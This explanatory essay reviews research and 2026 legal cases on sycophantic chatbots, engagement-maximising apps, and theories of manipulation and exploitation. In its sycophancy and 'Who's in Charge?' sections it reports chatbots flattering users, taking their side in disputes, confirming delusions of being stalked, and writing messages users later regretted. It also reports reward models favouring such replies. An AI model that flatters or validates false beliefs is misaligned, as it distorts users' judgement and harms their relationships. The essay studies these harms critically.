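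Developers usually collect people's preferences after single exchanges, when a warm chatbot has its largest advantage. A company that collected them after a month of use would find a much smaller preference for warmth, and might build a plainer chatbot that people grow to like.

### What a month did for wellbeing

Before and after the month, people completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Users of warm and cold chatbots did equally well on both. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial would probably have detected even a fairly small average effect.

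People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. A user could reasonably report that each chat cheered them up and still be no happier at the end of the month.

These results compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would have been better off with none. The closest comparison is with people who had only one session. People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended up with about the same emotional health as that group. Those who discussed policy seemed to do slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations, but the paper's margin of error, 0.08 to 0.25, doesn't fit that estimate, which suggests a misprint. Within the four-week trial, which assigned topics at random, people who discussed personal matters ended up very slightly worse off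 than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better for them. This is plausible, but ten minutes a day is not much time. The researchers also told participants when to chat and paid them for it, so the trial could not measure whether people would stay up late because they couldn't stop talking to a companion. The participants were a cross-section of the public, and the average could hide serious harm to a few.

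### Advice from a chatbot that takes your side

Flattery can harm even someone who feels no attachment to a chatbot, because it makes the chatbot's advice worse. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer. The chatbot is likely to say yes, but it is also likely to say yes if asked whether films are getting shorter.

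Flattery makes agreement less informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance you were right in a quarrel. A frank friend would agree with you 80% of the time if you were right and 20% of the time if you were wrong, so their agreement should raise your confidence to 80%. A flatterer would agree 95% of the time if you were right and 85% of the time if you were wrong, so their agreement should raise it only to 95/(95 + 85), or about 53%. The flatterer does harm if you mistake them for the frank friend, because you become 80% confident when you should be about 53% confident.

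People do seem to make this mistake. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants then read a reply that either supported or criticised "their" behaviour. In the third experiment, people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

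The table shows how the supportive reply changed people's answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
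| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Repair here means apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

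A friendly tone made no difference to people's judgements of the dispute. This helps with the ambiguity in the steering trials, because it suggests that warmth and agreement can have separate effects. A chatbot could be kind to someone and still tell them to apologise. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgements just as much. A flattering friend may therefore do the same damage as a flattering chatbot. However, few friends are available at all hours, and the 11 AI models that Cheng and colleagues tested took the writer's side much more often than Reddit users did.

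### Did people prefer the chatbot that served them worse?

In all three experiments, people rated the supportive replies about 9–15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to use the chatbot again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title mainly refers to this willingness, which is much weaker than dependence in the ordinary sense.

For the imagined disputes, this is fairly good evidence that people prefer worse advice, if one accepts Reddit's verdict on who was at fault. The live chat is harder to interpret. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to do the opposite, whatever the user had done. Some participants must have been largely in the right. For them the critical chatbot gave the bad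 advice, and being pressured into an apology didn't make them better off.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the gap in the table could come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. People preferred the supportive chatbot to one that had just condemned them, but they might have liked a balanced one equally well. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral baseline was difficult to construct because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also recorded what people intended to do after one conversation, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* points out that these interactions were brief.

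Flattery has similar effects on political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, using subjects such as gun control. Participants stated their position and how certain they were of it before being randomly assigned a chatbot to talk to, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. A short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and increased their certainty, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. The paper was still an unreviewed preprint when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

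Rathje and colleagues also found that the one-sided facts in the flattery accounted for its effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, while the validation accounted for their enjoyment. If that is right, a chatbot could acknowledge people's concerns and still give them both sides of the evidence, without losing much of what they enjoy.

A disagreeable chatbot would be hard to sell, however, because people saw it as highly biased and the sycophantic one as unbiased. Cheng and colleagues also found that people described supportive chatbots as "objective" and "honest", and that flattery had more effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. Users who can't detect flattery can't easily decide to leave a chatbot because of it. Still, becoming more certain isn't always harmful. Someone whose opinion was already sound has lost little, except perhaps some readiness to change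 their mind later.

### Conversations that people might regret

Experiments on volunteers have to avoid serious risks, so evidence about the worst conversations comes from actual use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could disempower users, which they defined as giving users false beliefs, replacing their own moral judgements or leading them to act against their values.

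Other Claude models graded the conversations so that people didn't have to read them. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, in which the chatbot confirmed delusions or invented information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these.

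Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In some cases, the chatbot wrote out romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. In others, it used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were stalking them.

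The chatbot often started this by validating something the user already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. Users typically came back for more and built on each confirmation. The users' lack of restraint and the chatbot's lack of resistance seem to have reinforced each other.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This real-world result resembles the earlier one, in which simulated users rewarded bad advice, and it suggests why training on such ratings is risky. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more disempowering of two replies.

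But the study mostly measured potential harm. Asking a chatbot to write a difficult message can be sensible, and some people are happy to be told what to do. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In about 0.05% of conversations the user had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in about 0.02% they had acted against their values. Some regretted sending messages the chatbot had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss many cases, because few people return to a chatbot to say its advice went wrong.

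The grading could also err in the other direction. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels. The rates are so low that a few false alarms in every ten thousand conversations would change them considerably. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also biased, since most people never leave one. The proportion of rated conversations with such problems rose during 2025, which might reflect changes in the model, in who was leaving ratings or in how much people trusted it.

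### Why heavy users may be lonelier

Two 2025 studies by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab are often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. Phang and colleagues examined emotional use of ChatGPT, and Fang and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable.

Calling the study "randomised" is misleading here, because Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of chatbot (text or voice) and the kind of conversation but let people decide how long to chat. A heavy, lonely user in the data could therefore be someone who became lonely and turned to a chatbot for company, someone who spent every evening with a chatbot and became lonely after they stopped seeing friends, or someone whose breakup left them lonely and also led them to chat more.

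Measuring loneliness at the start helps, but it doesn't account for later events. Of two people who are equally lonely on the first day, one may lose a job in the second week. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to vary chatbot use at random, for instance by paying some heavy users to cut down, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did with social media.

Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing how often everyone chatted, but this meant they studied only light use. So the experiments with the clearest evidence of cause and effect provide little evidence about heavy users, and the studies that include heavy users can't establish the cause. A month of short chats did no measurable damage, but hours a day could still be bad for people. It could also be that lonely people simply like chatbots.

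### Studies that find benefits

Other studies report that chatbots help. De Freitas and colleagues, who later counted manipulative farewells, reported in 2024 that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed students who used Replika, and some said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. In a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025), symptoms improved more among users of a chatbot developed for mental health treatment than among people on a waiting list.

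These results conflict less with the steering trials than they seem to, partly because of timing. A person who feels less lonely immediately after a chat may be just as lonely by the end of the month, and Kirk and colleagues found this kind of brief improvement in mood. A company could accurately cite the short-term improvement while a critic accurately cited the results after a month.

The studies also used different comparisons. A chatbot is more likely to look beneficial when compared with a waiting list, or an evening alone with nothing to do, than with another chatbot that is equally helpful but less friendly. If both the warm and cold chatbots in the steering trials had done people some good, comparing them with each other would not have shown it. The small apparent benefit from discussing policy hints that this may have happened.

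The studies also sampled different people. A companion chatbot may do more for someone with no one to talk to than for someone with plenty of friends, who has little loneliness to relieve. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of the public, so their average could hide a large benefit to a lonely minority, or a large harm. The students in the Replika survey had chosen the app and kept using it, and people it had failed were presumably less likely to be surveyed. The students' reports of help in a crisis should be taken seriously, but they can't show how many people the app helped for each one it harmed.

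Finally, the products have different purposes. A treatment chatbot succeeds when the patient gets better, even if the patient then stops using it. Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a general-purpose model, not one trained for therapy. Good results from a treatment chatbot are therefore weak evidence that people benefit from a companion app that earns more when its users stay.

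## What separates an exploitative system from a merely popular one?

A company doesn't necessarily wrong people by building a product they use for hours. To explain when it does, philosophers mostly rely on the ideas of manipulation, which concerns how someone influences a person, and exploitation, which concerns what someone gains from a person's weakness. Neither has an agreed definition, so it helps to apply the main proposed definitions to a single case.

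Suppose a video app truthfully notifies Nina at ten most evenings that someone she follows has posted. The software, rather than anyone at the company, picked that time. It tried various hours, recorded when she opened the app, and settled on ten, when she has usually finished her chores and is bored. She generally opens the app and watches for forty minutes.

### Is the notification manipulative?

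*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting a vulnerability in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison, since someone who hears an argument or a threat usually knows how the other person is trying to influence them.

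Nina can't see why the notification comes at ten. If boredom makes her a worse judge of whether to open the app, the timing fits this definition fairly well. Susser and colleagues give a more troubling example from a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents. According to the report, the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts.

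If the app showed Nina why her phone buzzes at ten o'clock, she could take the timing into account when deciding whether to open it, and by this definition the manipulation would stop. But she might still open the app. The definition also covers some influences that help people. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, though the benefits may justify it.

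In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle surveys rival accounts of manipulation and points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. The companion apps that plead with users who say goodbye are similarly open about it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

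Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery that puts someone in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, unwarranted guilt or too much attention to something unimportant. Nina's notification is true, so it involves little trickery. It would be trickery if the app claimed that a friend had messaged her when nobody had. Others define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. A single notification exerts hardly any pressure, but a warning that she will lose a 200-day streak at midnight exerts more.

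Noggle's own theory, published in 2025, combines trickery and pressure. He argues that a manipulator induces a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind or a choice against the person's better judgement. This account best fits a lack of restraint. The notification manipulates Nina if she had decided on an early night and it works because she gives in, but not if she was looking for something to watch. The same message can therefore manipulate one user and not another. Noggle concedes that philosophers may not accept his claim that pressure works through weakness of will.

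Definitions of manipulation that require human-like intentions are hard to apply to software, which has none. Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator disregards whether the method of influence shows people a good reason to do what the manipulator wants. A system that chooses notification times only by how often people open the app fits this definition well. But so would many other tested features, including a brighter icon that nobody minds.

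Even if the notification is manipulative, it may not make Nina less able to run her own life. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. If so, critics who say an app reduces people's autonomy need evidence of that as well as of manipulation.

### Looking for manipulation in a machine

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation by AI in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and discusses how researchers could measure each. It doesn't settle on a definition of manipulation.

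A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and checking for a path from the system's action, through some change in the person, to the reward. Software rewarded only for tonight's visit can make use of a user's existing boredom. If it were rewarded for visits over many months, it would also have an incentive to build the user's habit of reaching for their phone whenever they have nothing to do. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since the system may lack the data or capacity to discover it.

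Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They make no claim about consciousness. One way to test for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. If Nina starts working nights and the notification moves to her new idle hour, its timing is not accidental.

Covertness is hard to measure. If researchers ask a user whether she realised that the app was timing its messages to her boredom, she learns about the timing from the question, and people tend to agree with leading questions.

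Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Nina might have slept, watched television or opened a rival app, and whether the notification looks harmful could depend on which of these it is compared with. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing the comparison involves a value judgement, even if the resulting measurement looks technical.

### Is it exploitation?

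The philosopher Alan Wertheimer understood exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argued that it can occur even in a deal that benefits both sides. Suppose a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stuck in a blizzard and charges $2,000 for a job that normally costs $100. The motorist agrees and is much better off than if the driver had never come, but the price is still unfair. Wertheimer judged a price's fairness roughly by what the motorist would have paid in a competitive market.

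Nina gives the company her attention instead of money, and nobody knows how many minutes would be a fair exchange for a video. The two-selves model suggests one way to judge whether the company takes unfair advantage of her. In that model, the content with the longest sessions can leave the user no better off than if she had stayed away, while the company still sells her attention to advertisers. If the company designed the deal and gets all the gains from it, this looks like unfair advantage even though the user has lost nothing overall.

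The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez make a stronger charge against social media companies because they think many users do lose. They start from Allen Wood's view that to exploit someone is to use that person's weakness for one's own ends. This is often harmless, as when a lawyer exploits a hole in the other side's argument. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that it becomes wrong when it involves disrespect.

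Bhargava and Velasquez argue that platforms disrespect users in how they adapt to them. Unpredictable rewards, "likes" and endless scrolling keep people on a platform, and the company uses its record of what each person does there to make the platform harder for that person to resist, whereas a cigarette doesn't change to suit the smoker. Stopping is also unusually difficult, because people can avoid casinos but can hardly avoid the internet, where they keep seeing reminders of what they gave up. To the objection that social media does a lot of good, Bhargava and Velasquez reply that companies could let people keep in touch without these features.

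The software did learn the ten o'clock slot from Nina's own behaviour. The charge of exploitation would apply to her almost exactly if she were addicted, but it hardly applies if she is merely bored, because it depends on serious harm. Some of the evidence that Bhargava and Velasquez cite for widespread addiction is weak, such as a survey in which 59% of 313 social media users felt addicted. Anderson and Wood found that far more Instagram users call themselves addicted than report the symptoms. The charge is therefore strongest for a minority, although a small percentage of a platform's users can be millions of people.

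### Novels, regrets and other people's business

Nina could turn off her notifications, but she doesn't, and she keeps watching, which is some evidence that she likes the videos. Holding attention is also a respectable aim. In a discussion published by the US think tank American Compass, a writer remarks that authors try to lure readers on to the next sentence and page, much as Facebook tries to keep people on its site.

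Neither length nor personal tailoring makes a product exploitative. A long series of thrillers can take up months of evenings, and people stay up late with a novel and regret it the next morning. A good librarian also chooses books for each borrower based on what they enjoyed before.

Critics of popular entertainment have long mistaken their own tastes for other people's interests. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative. Noggle reports that Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the choices of people poorer than themselves. Critics of feeds risk the same mistake. A professor who would never watch strangers shouting in a car park may conclude too quickly that nobody could want to.

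Bhargava and Velasquez think there are worse insults than paternalism. A paternalist at least considers what is good for someone, whereas a company can maximise attention without doing so. That may be true, but it doesn't give outsiders the right to decide what Nina should watch.

A better reply is to judge the app by Nina's own standards. If she is happy with her forty minutes when she reflects on them calmly, critics have little to complain about on her behalf, however silly the videos are. If she wishes she watched for only ten, she has grounds for complaint herself. The American phone users who set limits on themselves without being paid were judging their own behaviour in this way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask people how much time they want to spend next month, take the answer into account, and ask afterwards whether they approve of the changes.

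Nina's considered judgement can also be wrong, since she may want to look respectable or may plan too strictly. The app may also have changed what she wants, so her answers before and after using it could conflict, and it isn't obvious which should count. Asking her more than once would help, as would seeing what she does with a tool that lets her act on her answer. If she says in January that she wants to use the app less, sets a limit, and is still glad of it in March, it becomes difficult to argue that she said so only to look respectable.

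### When everyone stays because everyone else does

Someone can be right to stay on a platform and still wish it didn't exist. Economists usually measure a product's value to people by how much they would need to be paid to give it up. This assumes that everyone else keeps using it. If Nina's friends arrange their evenings on an app, part of the payment she would want is compensation for being left out.

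In an invented example, compared with a world without the app, Nina is $20 a month worse off if she and her friends all use it, and $70 a month worse off if she alone quits, because she misses the jokes and invitations.

Value of staying while the others stay = −20 − (−70) = +$50

Value of the app's existence = −20 − 0 = −$20

A user might demand $50 to leave an app by herself, but pay up to $20 for everyone, including her, to leave. A researcher who asked only how much she would need to be paid to leave by herself would conclude that the app was good for her.

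In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested whether TikTok and Instagram make college students better off, using experiments that gave the students real incentives to answer truthfully. By the standard measure, both platforms did. Once the researchers included the harm that users cause to people who stay away, the estimated benefit turned negative for both. Students wanted to be paid to quit on their own, but many would have paid for everyone to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist.

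College students are close to an ideal population for finding such a trap, since they are young and see the same people every day. A retired man who watches gardening videos would lose little social contact by leaving TikTok. The students also had to put a price on everyone leaving without being able to try it. If they imagined that their friends would meet in person, they may have been too hopeful, because the friends might move to another app. And someone who would pay for everyone to leave may be thinking partly of what is good for the others, which reintroduces paternalism.

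A trap doesn't prove exploitation either. In an earlier draft, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) give luxury brands as another example of a trap, because people without them can seem low in status. A plain chronological feed could trap people in the same way if all their friends were on it. But the experiments do undermine the claim that people's continued use shows that a platform benefits them. They also give a reason to look closely at features that make people lose more by staying away, such as Snapchat's count of consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged pictures.

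### Five tests

Together, these definitions suggest evidence that researchers could collect about a particular feature, but none of them gives a company or a critic a simple rule.

| Question | Evidence in the company's favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do users endorse their use on reflection? | Planned and actual use are close, and few people want a limit | Many people set limits, pay for them or repeatedly regret their use |
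| Do the gains come from those with least self-control? | Extra use is spread evenly, or comes from people who are glad of it | Extra use comes mostly from people who already overran their plans |
| Does the tactic survive disclosure? | People who know how it works respond much as before and keep it switched on | The effect disappears, or people switch the feature off |
| Is leaving easy? | Leaving takes about as much effort as joining, and people who try to leave succeed | The company adds steps, delays or appeals, and people give up |
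| Did the company keep it after learning of harm? | The company changed the feature, or had good evidence that the harm was small or outweighed | The company knew of serious harm and kept the feature because it raised engagement |

Reflective endorsement is the most important of these because the other results are hard to interpret without it. Researchers should ask about the product as a whole and about the particular feature, since Nina might love the app and resent its notifications. They should also ask whether she would want everyone to leave. If she endorses her use only because her friends are there, the company has a weaker defence than her endorsement suggests.

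To test where the gains come from, a company has to measure users' self-control before the feature launches, for example by the gap between how long they plan to spend on the app and how long they do spend. It can then run an A/B test and compare the feature's effect on users with different levels of self-control. If notifications sent when users are bored add three minutes a day on average, that could mean three minutes for everybody, or 21 minutes for the tenth of users who already overran their plans the most and one minute for everyone else. In the second case, that tenth would supply 70% of the extra time. Heavy users may also be enthusiasts, so the researchers would have to ask them whether they wanted the extra minutes.

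To test disclosure, the company could add a line to the notification for some randomly chosen users: "We sent this now because you often open the app when you're bored." Others should get an equally long line about something neutral, because any extra text might put people off. An explanation placed in a settings menu wouldn't be a fair test, since hardly anyone would read it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a related approach for chatbots, in which an interface shows people the manipulative tactics in a conversation and the researchers use changes in belief to judge whether this protects them.

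A feature that fails this test depends on people not knowing how it works, which is strong evidence that it is exploitative. Passing is weaker evidence that a feature is not exploitative, because people can know how it works and still use it out of habit.

Ease of leaving is simpler to check. Bhargava and Velasquez report that around 2020, anyone who wanted to leave Facebook had to find the right entry in a menu of 13, get past photographs of friends who would "miss" them, and choose a reason for leaving. Permanent deletion didn't begin for 30 days, and logging in during that time cancelled it. A delay can protect people who change their minds, but the appeals using friends' photographs are harder to defend. Auditors could time the process, count how many people start it without finishing, and ask them why they stopped. Even a one-click delete button wouldn't remove the social losses that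 can keep people on a platform.

These tests distinguish a novel from an exploitative app better than the fact that a novel ends. The publisher has already been paid, so it earns nothing more when a reader with weak self-control stays up until three. Readers know what a cliffhanger is and enjoy it anyway, and they can stop by closing the book. Whether Nina's notification passes depends on the app that sends it. It would probably pass in a language-learning app whose users had asked for a reminder when they were idle. It would fail the first two tests in a video app that gained most of its extra viewing from people trying to get to bed, because the company would be profiting from choices that its users reject.

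What the company knew affects how much blame it deserves. If a team launches a notification in good faith and withdraws it when a study shows lost sleep, it has made a mistake, but if it reads the study and keeps the notification, it has accepted the harm for the sake of growth. To distinguish these cases, investigators need dated records of what staff found, who saw it and what they decided. They also need to know what the company chose not to study, because it could otherwise avoid blame by not asking users about their sleep.

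## Where have courts and regulators drawn the line?

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over records of what it knew. In 2026, cases against Meta produced two jury verdicts, a judge's order and a settlement of about $17 billion. European regulators have also targeted the design of feeds, but they look for a different kind of violation and need different evidence.

### A negligence verdict in Los Angeles

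On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman. Her lawyers said she started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that they focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, shields companies from liability for what their users post.

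In California, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to a harm, but it need not be the only cause. The jury could therefore accept that Kaley had other troubles and still decide in her favour. Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single ...", which may well be true, but the jury didn't have to find otherwise to reach its verdict.

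The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owes 70% and Google 30%, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). They also found that the companies had acted with malice and fraud, and recommended another $3 million to punish them. California law requires "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, whereas negligence only has to be more likely than not.

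Design and content are not entirely separate. An endless feed would probably not have kept Kaley scrolling if the posts had bored her, and her lawyers also blamed the recommendations, which depend on what the posts contain. Lawyers for both companies repeatedly objected at trial that the evidence touched on protected content.

The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. YouTube, which had argued at trial that it isn't social media, appealed within a week of Meta, according to KIRO 7's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict*. TikTok and Snap had settled with Kaley before the trial. Nearly 2,500 other people have similar claims in the same consolidated case. The verdict may affect what those claims are worth, but one person's history can't show how many of the others were harmed or what harmed them.

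### New Mexico and the feed that stayed the same

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law by making false or misleading statements about safety and by engaging in "unconscionable" trade practices. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) describes these practices as unfairly taking advantage of children's vulnerabilities and inexperience, which is close to the philosophers' idea of exploitation. The state didn't have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill.

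Meta's penalty was $375 million, at a maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies at least 75,000 violations. But the case is weaker evidence about engagement than that sum suggests, because it focused heavily on Meta's failure to prevent sexual predation and warn users about it, according to *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms* (Lima-Strong, 2026).

In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance. Governments have traditionally used this legal claim against things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. He compared the harm to factory pollution because, he wrote, it spreads beyond the platforms to families, schools, hospitals and the police. Meta had argued that it hadn't interfered with any public right, such as access to clean air, and that the state was ignoring the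 other apps young people use, according to Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*.

Besides the $567 million, Biedscheid ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* lists them, and these bear most directly on engagement:

- Teenagers may spend at most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined.
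- Meta must pause push notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, and during school hours in term time.
- Meta must hide the number of likes on posts.

The cap of ninety hours a month works out to three hours a day, so it affects only fairly heavy users. Under the limit on notifications, a 17-year-old in Santa Fe could no longer get one timed for a bored moment at half past ten, but she would still find the same feed as before if she opened Instagram.

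The state had also asked for changes to the feed. Judge Biedscheid agreed that Meta's addictive algorithms had contributed to a public nuisance, but he refused to order the changes. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as reasons he couldn't order Meta to change its algorithm or rein in infinite scroll and autoplay.

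Meta said it would appeal. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) reports that the order set no deadline for the changes and that many of them depend on knowing users' ages. Federal privacy law limits how Meta can check the ages of its youngest users.

### Seventeen billion dollars and no verdict

The largest case went to trial in August 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of designing features to addict children, hiding the risks and illegally collecting data on under-13s. Meta settled about a week into the trial, before the jury could decide the case. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying, and Mark Zuckerberg was due to follow.

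The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal covers claims by 47 states and that Meta will pay over ten years. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* says the judge approved a deal with 29 states, presumably because only those were suing in her court. Meta must strictly cap children's daily use, build in pauses and stop push notifications during school hours. An independent auditor will check how well the measures work, and the results could provide better evidence than most of the trials have.

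The payments of $1.7 billion a year come to less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta will pay about 30% of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar features and together pay the same amount. This condition saves Meta money if its rivals refuse, but it may also reflect a fear of losing users' time to less restrained rivals.

A settlement does not establish who was right. Meta may have settled because it feared the verdict or because it preferred a known cost to years of appeals.

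### What the companies' own documents showed

The trials did make internal documents public, including some about company goals. In their 2023 complaint, the states alleged that Zuckerberg's aims for the company in late 2015 included a 12% rise in time spent over three years. A strategy memo at the Los Angeles trial, which Common Dreams attributes to YouTube, argued that to win teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens".

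Others concern harm. In one, an Instagram employee wrote "We're basically pushers" and added that people were bingeing on the app so much they could no longer feel the reward. This resembles the gap between wanting and liking in Kirk and colleagues' trials, but it is only one employee's remark.

Court filings also described a 2020 internal Meta experiment, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had ended the project without publishing the findings. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because people who give up an app for a study usually know what the researchers hope to find. But a company with hundreds of millions of users could have run a better study, and probably would have if it had wanted to know the answer.

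Meta's lawyers answered that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful material. Its executives acknowledged "problematic use" but not addiction. One of its lawyers told the New Mexico jury that investing in safety was "good for business".

The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the most damaging lines from a huge number of documents, and an employee's alarmed message is not company policy. The documents are good evidence that people inside the companies worried about compulsive use, but much weaker evidence of how common such use was.

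### Europe's duty to look for harm

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator can act against a platform without showing that a particular user was harmed. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against those risks. A company can therefore break the law just by assessing its risks inadequately.

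On 6 February, the European Commission preliminarily accused TikTok of addictive design (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). It argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system together put people's brains into "autopilot mode". It also alleged that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

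TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram (Fakti, *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*).

On 6 November the Commission challenged the ranking itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

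ČT24's Czech report *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* (roughly, "TikTok is breaking the rules and leading users down rabbit holes, says the Commission") states that the European Commission thinks pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change what someone sees, because the algorithm puts watch time ahead of the user's stated wish. The Commission wants TikTok to give explicit preferences more weight and stop using watch time to choose recommendations.

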